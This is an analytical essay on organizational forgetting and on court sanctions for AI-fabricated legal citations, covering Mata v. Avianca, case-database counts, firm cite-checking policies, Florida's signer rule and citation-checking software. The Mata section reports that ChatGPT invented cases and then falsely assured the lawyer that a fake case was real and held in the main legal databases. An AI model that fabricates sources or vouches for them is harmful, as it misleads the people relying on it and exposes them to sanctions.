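### How fast knowledge fades

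Economists and management researchers often treat an organization's knowledge as a stock that shrinks over time unless something replenishes it:

*this month's stock = retention rate × last month's stock + new learning*

Suppose, for illustration, that an organization retains 90% of its stock of knowledge each month. With no new learning, half the stock is gone in 6.6 months and 28% remains after a year. To hold the stock at 100 units, the organization must add ten every month. If it instead runs a yearly refresher course that restores the stock to 100, the stock falls to 28 just before each course. With a course every three months, it never falls below about 73.

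Researchers have estimated actual rates of forgetting mostly from production records. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard analyzed the labor that went into each of 250 Lockheed L-1011 airliners built between 1970 and 1984. The direct labor needed per plane fell to about a sixth of the initial amount by the 112th plane, then rose again. A model in which experience only accumulates couldn't explain the rise, but one in which 96% of experience is retained each month fitted well.

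Benkard points out that the company could lose experience without any individual forgetting anything. Layoffs and turnover took experience out of the company, and a union agreement multiplied the effect by letting senior workers move into better jobs or displace junior colleagues. One opening could change who did as many as ten jobs. Also, only about 70% of experience carried over to a new version of the same plane. Similarly, when a vendor replaces one version of a tool with another, some of what users learned about the old version's mistakes might no longer apply.

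The table compares these rates. The monthly figures for launches assume steady decay over the year.

| Knowledge | Retained after a month | Retained after a year | Time until half is gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration | 90% | 28% | 6.6 months |
| Aircraft production (Benkard) | 96% | 61% | 17 months |
| Launch successes (Madsen and Desai) | 91% | 34% | 7.7 months |
| Launch failures (Madsen and Desai) | 99% | 89% | 6 years |

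Other estimates are in dispute. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that production knowledge depreciates rapidly, and their work on wartime shipbuilding became a standard example. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives, controlled for changes in the mix of ships, and found much lower rates of forgetting that "may well be zero". *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no depreciation in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry, and suggests that it may matter most where work is labor-intensive, individual workers do much of the learning and turnover is high. Some researchers who use the model, such as Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026)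 in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, fix the rate in advance instead of estimating it.

A constant rate also leaves out the shifts in attention that Haunschild and colleagues describe. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, simulate an organization whose knowledge grows when its attention to safety is high and decays when that attention drops. A serious error raises attention, which then fades. The simulation uses no new data, so it can only show what follows from its assumptions. In the model, organizations that strongly emphasize safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure.

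A hospital introduced an elaborate fix in 2001, but the problem later returned. The likely explanation, according to Psych Safety, a website that summarizes safety research, is that the fix worked for years and staff gradually stopped verifying because no errors reminded them of the danger.

Most measured rates of organizational forgetting come from manufacturing, where forgetting affects production immediately. When Lockheed lost experience, its next planes took more hours to build. But an office that stops checking an automated tool gets its work done faster and more cheaply, and it may not discover what it has lost until another error gets through.

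## Sanctions on lawyers for fabricated citations

When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side has a strong incentive to find the mistake, and the judge can punish it in a public order. Few other users of automated tools face that much scrutiny. If punishment and publicity can make people check a tool's work, the effect should be visible among lawyers.

A fabricated citation refers to a case, quotation or holding that does not exist. Generative AI can write convincing ones.

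### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca moved the case to federal court and, in January 2023, asked the judge to dismiss it because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel traced how Schwartz found his cases in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

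Schwartz had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue his side, which it did without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. It gave him summaries and excerpts but never a full opinion.

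Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, but he cited it anyway. Castel could not tell whether the search took place before the first filing or only before the second. Schwartz testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and that he "just never thought it could be made up."

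Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief because Schwartz could not practice in that court, could have caught the error. He read the brief for flow and grammar, but opened none of the cases and did not ask how Schwartz had found them. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, whom he had reason to trust after more than 25 years as colleagues, but Schwartz had relied on a tool he had never tested.

They filed the brief on March 1. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases it cited, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got an extra week by claiming to be on vacation, though Schwartz was the one away.

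The lawyers then submitted excerpts generated by ChatGPT. The *Varghese* excerpt named real judges, but Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The excerpt opens with a claim over one man's death, then turns to a different man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and received the answer that it was and that the main legal databases had it. He gave conflicting accounts of when and why he asked. The lawyers did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, after Castel had threatened sanctions.

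On June 22 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He thought $5,000 was enough, partly because the case had drawn much publicity and the lawyers seemed sincerely embarrassed. He wrote that if they had come clean in March or April, the record "would look quite different". He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

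If Schwartz's account is true, he believed there was no chance that a case had been invented. A lawyer who believes that sees no reason to check, however large the fine. But Mata's case was so widely reported that few lawyers could go on believing it for long. In the blog post *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled predicting in 2023 that the story would teach many lawyers to avoid the same mistake, an assumption he now called naive.

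### The count of cases since

Willison was linking to a database of the same name, *AI Hallucination Cases*, maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. He does not try to track every fake citation that reaches a court.

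The database held 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026 and 2,184 on October 10. The second figure comes from Vaquill, which sells legal data and analyzed the database two days later. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates, although some of the additions may have been older decisions that Charlotin had only just learned about.

Of the 1,492 American entries, Vaquill counted 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that people without a lawyer use the same tools as lawyers, often because they cannot get one. These people have no license to lose and little reason to follow legal news, so the lawyers' cases are the better test of deterrence.

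The table compares Vaquill's count with a narrower list from *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026). The list contains 50 federal rulings on whether to sanction lawyers for such errors under Rule 11, which requires them to make a reasonable inquiry before filing.

| Year | US database entries involving lawyers (Vaquill) | Federal Rule 11 rulings (Rodriguez) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 |
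| 2024 | 14 | 6 |
| 2025 | 207 | 43 (to November 21) |
| 2026 | 361 (to October 12) | not covered |

Other countries account for 692 of the database's entries. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth confirmed or suspected case in October 2026.

### Did lawyers check less?

These numbers rule out the most hopeful reading of *Mata*, that one famous embarrassment would teach the profession to look up its citations. They don't show that lawyers became less careful, because the number of decisions depends on three things:

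*decisions = AI-assisted filings × share containing a fabrication × chance that a court writes about it*

American entries involving lawyers rose 14.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. If courts were equally likely to catch and discuss a fabrication in both years, the share of AI-assisted filings containing one fell only if the number of AI-assisted filings grew more than 14.8-fold. If courts became more likely to catch and discuss fabrications, less growth would be enough. Suppose AI-assisted filings quadrupled and the chance that a fabrication led to a written decision tripled. Decisions would have risen 12-fold if the share of filings with a fabrication had stayed the same, so that share must have risen about 23% to produce a 14.8-fold increase. If both quadrupled, the share fell about 8%.

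New users probably don't explain the whole rise. Rodriguez cites a Law360 Pulse survey, published in March 2025, in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. If the number of users had grown 14.8-fold to reach 54%, fewer than 4% of lawyers would have been using it in 2024. But "at least one purpose" includes drafting emails, and lawyers who started with emails may have moved on to briefs in 2025. AI-assisted filings would then have grown faster than the number of users.

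Data on detection are worse. Judges and opposing lawyers have surely become more suspicious since 2023, when Schwartz's explanation was still new. Charlotin asks readers to send him cases and has built an automated reference checker, which should also help uncover fabrications. In all 50 of Rodriguez's cases, the court itself raised the question of sanctions, so the count depends heavily on how alert judges are and how willing to spend time on the matter.

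Judges still miss some fabricated citations. In a Georgia divorce case that Rodriguez describes, the trial judge issued an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on nonexistent cases. When the wife appealed, the lawyer filed a brief with eleven more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. In a California insurance case, Michael Wilner, who was hearing a dispute over evidence, found some of the authorities in a brief persuasive, looked them up, and discovered that they did not exist. He wrote that he had almost relied on them in an order.

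Nobody knows how many orders sanctioning lawyers for fabricated citations exist. Researchers could measure how lawyers' carefulness has changed by checking every citation in a random sample of briefs from each year. They would also have to identify which briefs were written with AI, which is harder. Even without that step, the share of all briefs with a fabricated citation would be more informative than a count of the lawyers who got caught.

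Growth has since slowed. At the pace of the first nine months or so, 2026 would end with about 460 American entries involving lawyers, a little over twice the 2025 total. Sanctions may be starting to deter lawyers, but AI use may also have less room left to grow. In another Law360 Pulse survey, which Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Decisions that Charlotin has yet to find will also raise the 2026 figure.

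### Switching tools instead of checking

Lawyers may also have drawn too narrow a lesson from *Mata*, as the students in the Berlin experiments did from the failures they saw. A lawyer who concluded that ChatGPT invents cases could have started looking up every citation, or bought a different product and trusted it.

At least some did the latter. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, but 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In a 2025 case that Rodriguez discusses, a lawyer defended a fake citation by pointing out that he had used Lexis+ AI, from a well-known legal publisher. The judge called good faith "no excuse" and fined him $3,500.

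Products like this search a database of real cases before they answer, which reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Not every hallucination is an invented case, and the tools have probably improved since. Still, a lawyer who switched to one in 2025 and stopped checking misjudged the risk.

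### Do the penalties deter?

Rodriguez argues that sanctions do not deter lawyers from submitting fabricated citations. Courts imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of the 50 cases he examined and punished lawyers under other powers in two more. Thirty-one cases involved fines, with a median total of $2,000 per case, and fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. He takes the rising number of cases as evidence that these fines are too small, and several judges agree. One wrote in May 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

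This argument has a timing problem as well as a counting problem. Rodriguez's list contains only four sanctions from before 2025. Two of them came in the last nine weeks of 2024, and only three of the four included a fine. State courts and disciplinary bodies had punished a few more lawyers. So when filings with fabricated cases began to multiply, lawyers had seen one notorious penalty and a handful of obscure ones. The surge in 2025 is strong evidence that *Mata*'s publicity was not enough. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of regular punishment, which had barely begun.

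A better reason to doubt small fines is that avoiding them doesn't justify the cost of checking. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each takes $20 of a lawyer's time to look up, or $400 in total. Suppose also that checking has a 90% chance of keeping a fabrication from reaching the court. If every fabrication that reached the court drew a $2,000 fine, the break-even rule would make checking worthwhile only if more than 22% of the lawyer's unchecked briefs contained one. If courts fine one such filing in ten, the expected fine is $200, and checking costs more than it saves even if every unchecked brief contains a fabrication.

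| Loss to a lawyer who gets caught | Break-even share of briefs with a fabrication, if courts always punish | If courts punish one in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 (median fine in Rodriguez's cases) | 22% | never pays |
| $50,000 (fine plus lost clients and reputation, assumed) | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| $85,568 (largest fee award in Rodriguez's cases) | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The middle row is a guess, but it is probably closer than the first row to what lawyers fear. Search results for a sanctioned lawyer's name may cost the lawyer far more than the fine. Castel reasoned similarly when he took the publicity into account. If publicity does cost more, the size of the fine is not the main deterrent, and raising it from $2,000 to $4,000 would change little.

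The lawyer's own loss also excludes other people's losses. In a case over Puerto Rican soccer with at least 55 defective citations, the court approved payment for 252.81 hours of the opposing lawyers' work, worth $24,492. A $2,000 fine paid to the court would have left their clients with that bill. Huang and colleagues model this problem, in which whoever decides how hard to check bears only part of the loss from a failure. Making the careless lawyer pay the other side's fees would shift more of the loss to that lawyer and compensate the people who did the checking.

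Rodriguez proposes letting courts order payment of the other side's fees on their own initiative. The current text of Rule 11 allows this only if that side files a motion for sanctions, though some judges have ordered payment without one.

He also wants a single standard of fault. Most federal appeals courts ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith when the judge raises the issue. Because of that rule, a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former attorney, escaped sanctions in 2024 for citing three fake cases. Cohen had supplied the cases, and the lawyer believed another attorney had found them. The judge saw "extreme carelessness" but no bad faith. LoDuca had similarly trusted a colleague, but he then swore to a document he knew nothing about and lied about a vacation.

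### Harsher punishment in 2026

Some courts have imposed much harsher sanctions than the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. The largest sum in Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers is $110,204, in an Oregon case with orders from December 2025 and March 2026. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case after three filings with false citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

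The typical penalty has changed less. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, imposed a $2,500 sanction in February 2026. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among 158 entries with a dollar figure, which isn't comparable to the $2,000 in Rodriguez's cases because it includes fee awards and state courts. Suspensions date back to at least November 2023, when Colorado suspended a lawyer. About a fifth of the American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

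The severity of sanctions also depended largely on what lawyers did after the errors were noticed. The Colorado lawyer had found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. Both appeals courts said that more candor would probably or possibly have earned a lighter penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors.

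Leniency for candor encourages lawyers to confess but weakens their incentive to check citations before filing. A lawyer who expects a light penalty for a prompt apology may put off checking until someone complains. But punishing honest and dishonest lawyers equally would remove the incentive to confess, and would probably lead to more conduct like Schwartz's in April 2023. Courts also need confessions to find out which tool failed and how. Of the 587 entries, 466 list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

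### The case against going further

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. Rodriguez recounts the history of this limit. In 1983 the Supreme Court made sanctions mandatory for violations. Critics complained that the change was too harsh, discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments, and led to a great deal of litigation about sanctions. In 1993 the Court restored judges' discretion.

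Rodriguez answers that nobody needs fake cases to make a bold argument, and he is plainly right about cases that do not exist. But many of the rulings he lists also involve real cases that did not support the point the lawyer cited them for. Lawyers have always disagreed about what cases stand for, and a heavy automatic penalty for misreading one could frighten lawyers who had read every page of the cases they cited.

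The 1993 amendments also created a safe harbor, which requires a party seeking sanctions to first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Rodriguez would abolish this for nonexistent authorities, because it lets a careless lawyer withdraw a brief without consequences and do the same thing again. It also leaves the opponent to pay for the research that exposed the fake. But the safe harbor gets false law out of a case quickly, without taking up the court's time. Fakes withdrawn this way may never appear in a judge's decision, so the safe harbor probably also keeps some failures out of Charlotin's database. A compromise would keep the 21 days but require the lawyer to pay for the other side's work and tell the court what happened.

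Harsher sanctions can also fail to deter people who do not weigh the risk. Some lawyers still believe that the product they bought cannot invent cases, or that a colleague has already checked the citations, so they expect almost no penalty however large the fine. Suspensions cannot apply to the people representing themselves in 885 of the entries, and a large fee award could ruin someone who went to court alone because they could not afford a lawyer.

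For lawyers who do weigh the odds, a higher chance of getting caught deters as well as a higher penalty. In the example above, fining every fabrication $2,000 deters as much as fining one in ten $20,000. Fining every fabrication is fairer to the lawyers who get caught, and it stops more false cases before a judge relies on them. But someone has to look up the citations in every brief, and courts have rarely had the staff to do that by hand.

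## New checking rules in law firms, courts and legal databases

If courts can't check every citation, someone else has to. Since 2023, law firms have written policies that assign this checking to their own lawyers. Some judges have required whoever signs a filing to vouch for the authorities it cites, and others now blame opposing lawyers who fail to notice a fake citation. It is harder to find out whether anyone checks more as a result, because court records include the policies but rarely show daily practice.

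### Gordon Rees

Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, which is on the Am Law 100 list of the highest-earning US law firms, adopted an AI policy on June 28, 2023, six days after Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. The policy banned AI programs that the firm's technology department had not approved and forbade lawyers to send AI-generated material outside the firm before verifying it.

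Two years later Cassie Preston, a senior counsel in the Atlanta office, filed false citations in the bankruptcy of Jackson Hospital in Alabama. Judge Christopher Hawkins recounts what happened in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025). Preston represented a creditor as a favor to a close friend. She had little bankruptcy experience and did not consult the firm's bankruptcy group. At two hearings in July 2025, Hawkins told her that her sources did not support her argument. She responded with a motion that contained invented quotations and citations to cases that did not exist.

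Opposing lawyers pointed this out. Preston filed two more papers less than 90 minutes before the hearing on the motion. They reused an invented quotation and attributed it to a different case. Hawkins asked whether AI had played any part in the motion, and Preston said no. According to Law360's *Gordon Rees 'Profoundly Embarrassed' By Atty's AI Mistakes* (2025), she later said that she had not used AI herself but knew that someone else had.

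The dates matter because a false citation filed before a policy existed can't show that the policy failed.

| Date | What the firm did | Filings and rulings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 28, 2023 | Adopted its first AI policy | |
| July 29, 2025 | | Preston's motion with false citations |
| July 30, 2025 | Revised the AI policy, unaware of the motion | |
| August 26, 2025 | | Preston's two further papers |
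| September 19, 2025 | Adopted a cite-checking policy | |
| Mid-October 2025 | Trained partners at its annual retreat | |
| By October 23, 2025 | Paid or tendered $55,721.20 for the other side's legal fees | |
| November 14, 2025 | | Doubtful citations in *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Van de Pol* |
| November 20, 2025 | | Hawkins finds that the firm took reasonable steps |
| December 3, 2025 | | A judge cautions the lawyer in *Villalovos-Gutierrez* |
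| February 2026 | | An opponent alleges false citations in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* |

Preston filed her motion under the 2023 policy and her two later papers under the revised one, so none of them shows that the cite-checking policy failed. Gordon Rees (2025) argued to the court that the errors would not have happened if she had followed its AI policy. That is probably right, but the firm had no record that she had acknowledged either version. She told Hawkins that she had reviewed the firm's handbook when she joined and did not remember everything in it.

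The September cite-checking policy is better designed than the AI policy. The AI policy required lawyers to verify material they knew came from AI, which is little help when they receive a draft from someone else and may not know AI was used. The cite-checking policy requires lawyers to check every filing in full, including whether it describes the cited cases accurately.

Eight weeks after the firm adopted it, the parties in a California dispute over dairy workers' pay and housing filed a joint statement. In that case, *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Van de Pol* (2025), Judge Carolyn Delaney of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California listed five of the defendants' citations that were inaccurate or referred to nonexistent cases, and said others did not support the points they were cited for. She warned the defendants' lawyer but imposed no sanction, and did not determine whether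 AI had produced the errors.

Delaney's order does not name the law firm, but Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* identifies it as Gordon Rees. The firm's new policy requires accurate citations in anything the firm files, so the citations broke the policy whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

In *Huynh*, the opposing law firm, Bach Mili, alleges that a Gordon Rees brief misquoted several cases and reversed the holdings of others. For example, the brief allegedly cited *Doppes v. Bentley Motors* against imposing a severe sanction, when the court in *Doppes* had ordered one. Bach Mili also says that the same partner handled both *Huynh* and *Villalovos-Gutierrez*. If so, he was in the group the October training was for. Bach Mili did not directly accuse him of using AI, and Above the Law points out that lawyers were overstating what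 cases held long before ChatGPT. No ruling on the accusation has come to light.

One confirmed lapse shows that the policy did not reach everyone, but it is weak evidence about whether lapses became rarer. Suppose the firm files 500 briefs a week, and one in 1,000 contained a false citation before the policy. Without any improvement, the firm would file an average of four such briefs in eight weeks. If the policy prevented three-quarters of them, the average would be one, and there would still be a 63% chance of at least one.

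The firm could find out by checking a random sample of its lawyers' filings from before and after September 2025. It has already done something similar for one lawyer. After the court's order, a partner went through about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared, checked the citations in her court filings, and found one more case, in Georgia, with an AI-generated error.

Hawkins had no such sample when he declined to sanction the firm. He relied on its policies, its training, the money it had paid and the review of Preston's work. He had also asked whether courts had sanctioned or reprimanded any other Gordon Rees lawyer for false citations in the past three years. The firm's chief legal officer said no, but that answer covers only lawyers who got caught. Hawkins noticed that the firm couldn't show its lawyers had seen the policies. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon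 Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that he ordered the firm to send them to every attorney with his opinion, collect acknowledgments and certify that it had done so. He gave that order six days after the *Villalovos-Gutierrez* statement.

### Other firms

In its own defense, Gordon Rees cited another Alabama case that closely resembles its own, *Johnson v. Dunn*. Lawyers at a different firm had filed two motions with five citations invented by ChatGPT, although their firm had also had an AI policy since 2023. The firm reviewed two years of those lawyers' filings in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them, and found no other fake citations. It then began requiring someone to confirm that every authority exists and is relevant before a document goes out. In July 2025 the judge released the firm from further discipline. No repeat has come to light there,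 but with only two firms and one confirmed lapse between them, luck or firm size could explain the difference.

Some firms had no AI policy before a failure. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case in Charlotin's database, an unlicensed law clerk put a fake case from ChatGPT in a petition, and neither of the lawyers responsible read the petition before filing it. The firm wrote an AI policy after the court demanded an explanation, but a rule requiring lawyers to read what they file would have addressed the failure more directly.

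Judges often give credit for such policies. In April 2026 a judge in San Jose declined to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly fake citation, partly because the lawyer said her firm had taken steps to prevent another, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania judge told a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a "lesson". This gives a firm in trouble a strong reason to write a policy quickly but less reason to check whether anyone follows it, since evidence that people don't could end up in front of the same judge.

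*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a May 2026 motion by T. Michael Morgan, of the injury firm Morgan & Morgan, to appear in a Massachusetts case. A Wyoming court had sanctioned Morgan the year before over eight cases that his firm's in-house AI platform had invented. The Massachusetts judge denied the motion, writing that Morgan had "made no showing that he has learned from his mistakes". Some lawyers don't learn from theirs, as Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* shows.

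### Where a cite-checking rule breaks

A rule that every citation must be checked can fail because nobody in particular has to do the checking. In a Kansas patent case, a judge found that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 over a brief with citations invented by ChatGPT. None of them had checked it, according to FindLaw. In Washington, a lawyer filed a brief in which all nine citations were wrong in some way. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* reports that his co-counsel, from another firm, admitted they had not verified his work. They were not sanctioned. The Gordon Rees policy leaves some of this risk, because a lawyer can satisfy it by confirming that a colleague on the case has checked the citations, and a quick "yes" by email might be enough.

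The check can also come too early. A California lawyer, Kevin Little, told a court that false citations appeared in a later draft of his brief after he ran a cite check with a tool called OpenCase, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations* (2026). This is his explanation, not a finding. But any later edit, by a person or a program, can add an unchecked error, so the version to check is the one about to be filed.

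That is also when time is shortest. The lawyer who wrote the Kansas brief said he had been afraid of missing a deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a lawyer who had used Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion with "phantom" quotations blamed "tight time constraints". At ten minutes per citation, a brief with 20 citations takes more than three hours to check. If a policy doesn't reserve those hours, lawyers have to find them when they have the least time to spare. The policy could at least require lawyers who can't find the time to cut any authority that nobody has opened.

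Finally, most of these rules leave little evidence of whether anyone obeyed them. Signed acknowledgments, like those Hawkins ordered, show only that lawyers received a policy. A more useful record would list each citation with the name of the person who opened the case and the page that supports the point. A supervisor could then recheck a few entries. Some people will fill in the list without really reading the cases, much as some students in the Berlin experiments opened the right readings and took nothing in, but rechecking even a small sample should expose the worst cases.

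Lawyers neglected to check their citations before they used AI to draft. The judge in *Hill v. Workday* (2025) cites a 1988 appeals decision that upheld sanctions partly for citing rules of law that didn't exist.

### What courts require of signers

Federal judges began issuing standing orders on generative AI in 2023, in response to *Mata*. According to Crowell & Moring's *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*, some orders remind signers that they remain responsible for what they file, others require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and a few ban drafting with it outright. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that fake citations have persisted despite these orders and courses on the ethical use of AI. The orders may still have reduced the number of fakes.

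A judge's staff can use disclosures to decide which briefs to check. This worked best when AI use was rare. A clerk who checks only the briefs that disclose AI use avoids nine-tenths of the work if one brief in ten discloses it, but only one-tenth if nine in ten do. Disclosure also depends on signers knowing how a draft was made and being willing to admit it. Preston didn't admit it when a judge asked her directly, and the co-counsel in the Washington case said they hadn't known.

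On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced the AI disclosure and certification orders that several of the state's judicial circuits had each adopted. Under *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), lower courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use in their filings. Instead, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a law license, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a false representation with penalties that range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

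The wording of Florida's new clause on authorities may add to an old duty, though NY Daily Record (2026) calls it borderline absurd to put something so basic in writing. Signers in Florida also represent that there are good grounds for a document, but only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualifier, so a lawyer who sincerely trusted a colleague or a research product has still made a false representation if the case doesn't exist, even if a judge may decide not to punish it. That removes the excuse that saved Michael Cohen's lawyer in New York.

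The rule took effect on June 15, and there is no published evidence yet of its effects. Florida would be a good place to study them. Researchers could check random samples of briefs from before and after that date for fabrications, and compare circuits that already had their own orders with circuits that had none. If fabrications fell only in circuits without earlier orders, certification probably helped. If they rose in circuits that had orders, the lost disclosure requirements may have been helping to prevent them.

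### Making the other side check

Opposing lawyers are well placed to catch fabricated citations because they have to answer the argument and they benefit if it fails. Some courts now expect them to do so. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025. The court fined one lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and found his appeal frivolous, but it refused to make him pay the other side's fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not reported the fabrications. Two months later, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations to nonexistent cases, though it did not sanction him.

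In a California dispute over custody of a dog, two invented cases passed from a lawyer's letter into a court order. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited the cases in the letter. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, answered it without noticing they were fake, then put them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Torres Campos appealed on the ground that the order relied on fake law. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that it did, but held that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had written the fake cases into the order.

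Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Rule 11 places its duties on the person who signs. Another issue is who pays the legal fees. In the Jackson Hospital case, the hospital and its lender incurred $55,721.20 in fees answering Preston's motion and seeking sanctions. They recovered the money only because her firm chose not to fight, and a poorer opponent might never recover it.

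Checks by both sides can catch fewer fabricated citations than one careful check if each side relies on the other. Suppose the lawyer who signs a filing catches 80% of fabrications and the opponent catches 80% of the rest, so that 4% reach the judge unnoticed. If both relax and each catches only half of the fabrications it sees, 25% get through, compared with 20% if a careful signer checked alone. A judge also cannot assume that the opponent is careful. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, and in June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

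Refusing to award fees to lawyers who missed an opponent's fake citations, as the court did in *Noland*, seems a reasonable compromise. It gives lawyers a reason to check the other side's citations without treating them as if they had written the fake ones themselves.

### The fake case in the databases

In *Mata*, Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions order, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, copied the order into their collections, including the fake opinion's full text, and turned the opinion's citations into links to other fake cases. A law librarian noticed and wrote to his contacts at the companies. UNC Law Library recounts that within days both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text of the fake opinion with an image that researchers could view but not search or click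 through.

Both now put a warning above any decision that discusses suspected fabrications, and try not to link the fake citations to anything. This protects lawyers who are tired or running late, or who have never heard of *Mata*. The work falls to a few editors instead of every lawyer who runs a search.

By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count. Only one had cited *Varghese*, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court opinion about a lawyer's unsupported quotations and citations (Elrod, 2026). The low number is encouraging but weak evidence for the databases' fix, because *Varghese* is probably the best-known fake case in the world and judges would have avoided it anyway. The count also leaves out lawyers' briefs. The better argument for the fix is that a researcher who comes across the case no longer finds any text to rely on.

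Both services have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation, and Lexis was introducing a new design in June 2026 to stop this. On June 5, Lexis had its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw had its own on 797. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what they collect, but editors have probably missed some decisions too. The warnings also cover only fakes that someone has already found, so they don't protect against newly invented ones.

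### What citation checkers can catch

Several companies and researchers offer software that automatically checks a brief's citations for new fakes, such as Charlotin's PelAIkan. How much these tools can do depends on the kind of error. A Lexis representative quoted by UNC Law Library distinguishes four kinds.

| Error | What would expose it | Can software do this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation that leads to no case | Looking it up | Yes, if the database is complete |
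| Invented case name on a real citation | Comparing the name with the case found there | Yes |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Searching the text of the opinion | Mostly, though edited quotations cause false alarms |
| Invented holding from a real case | Reading the opinion | Not reliably; a lawyer should read it |

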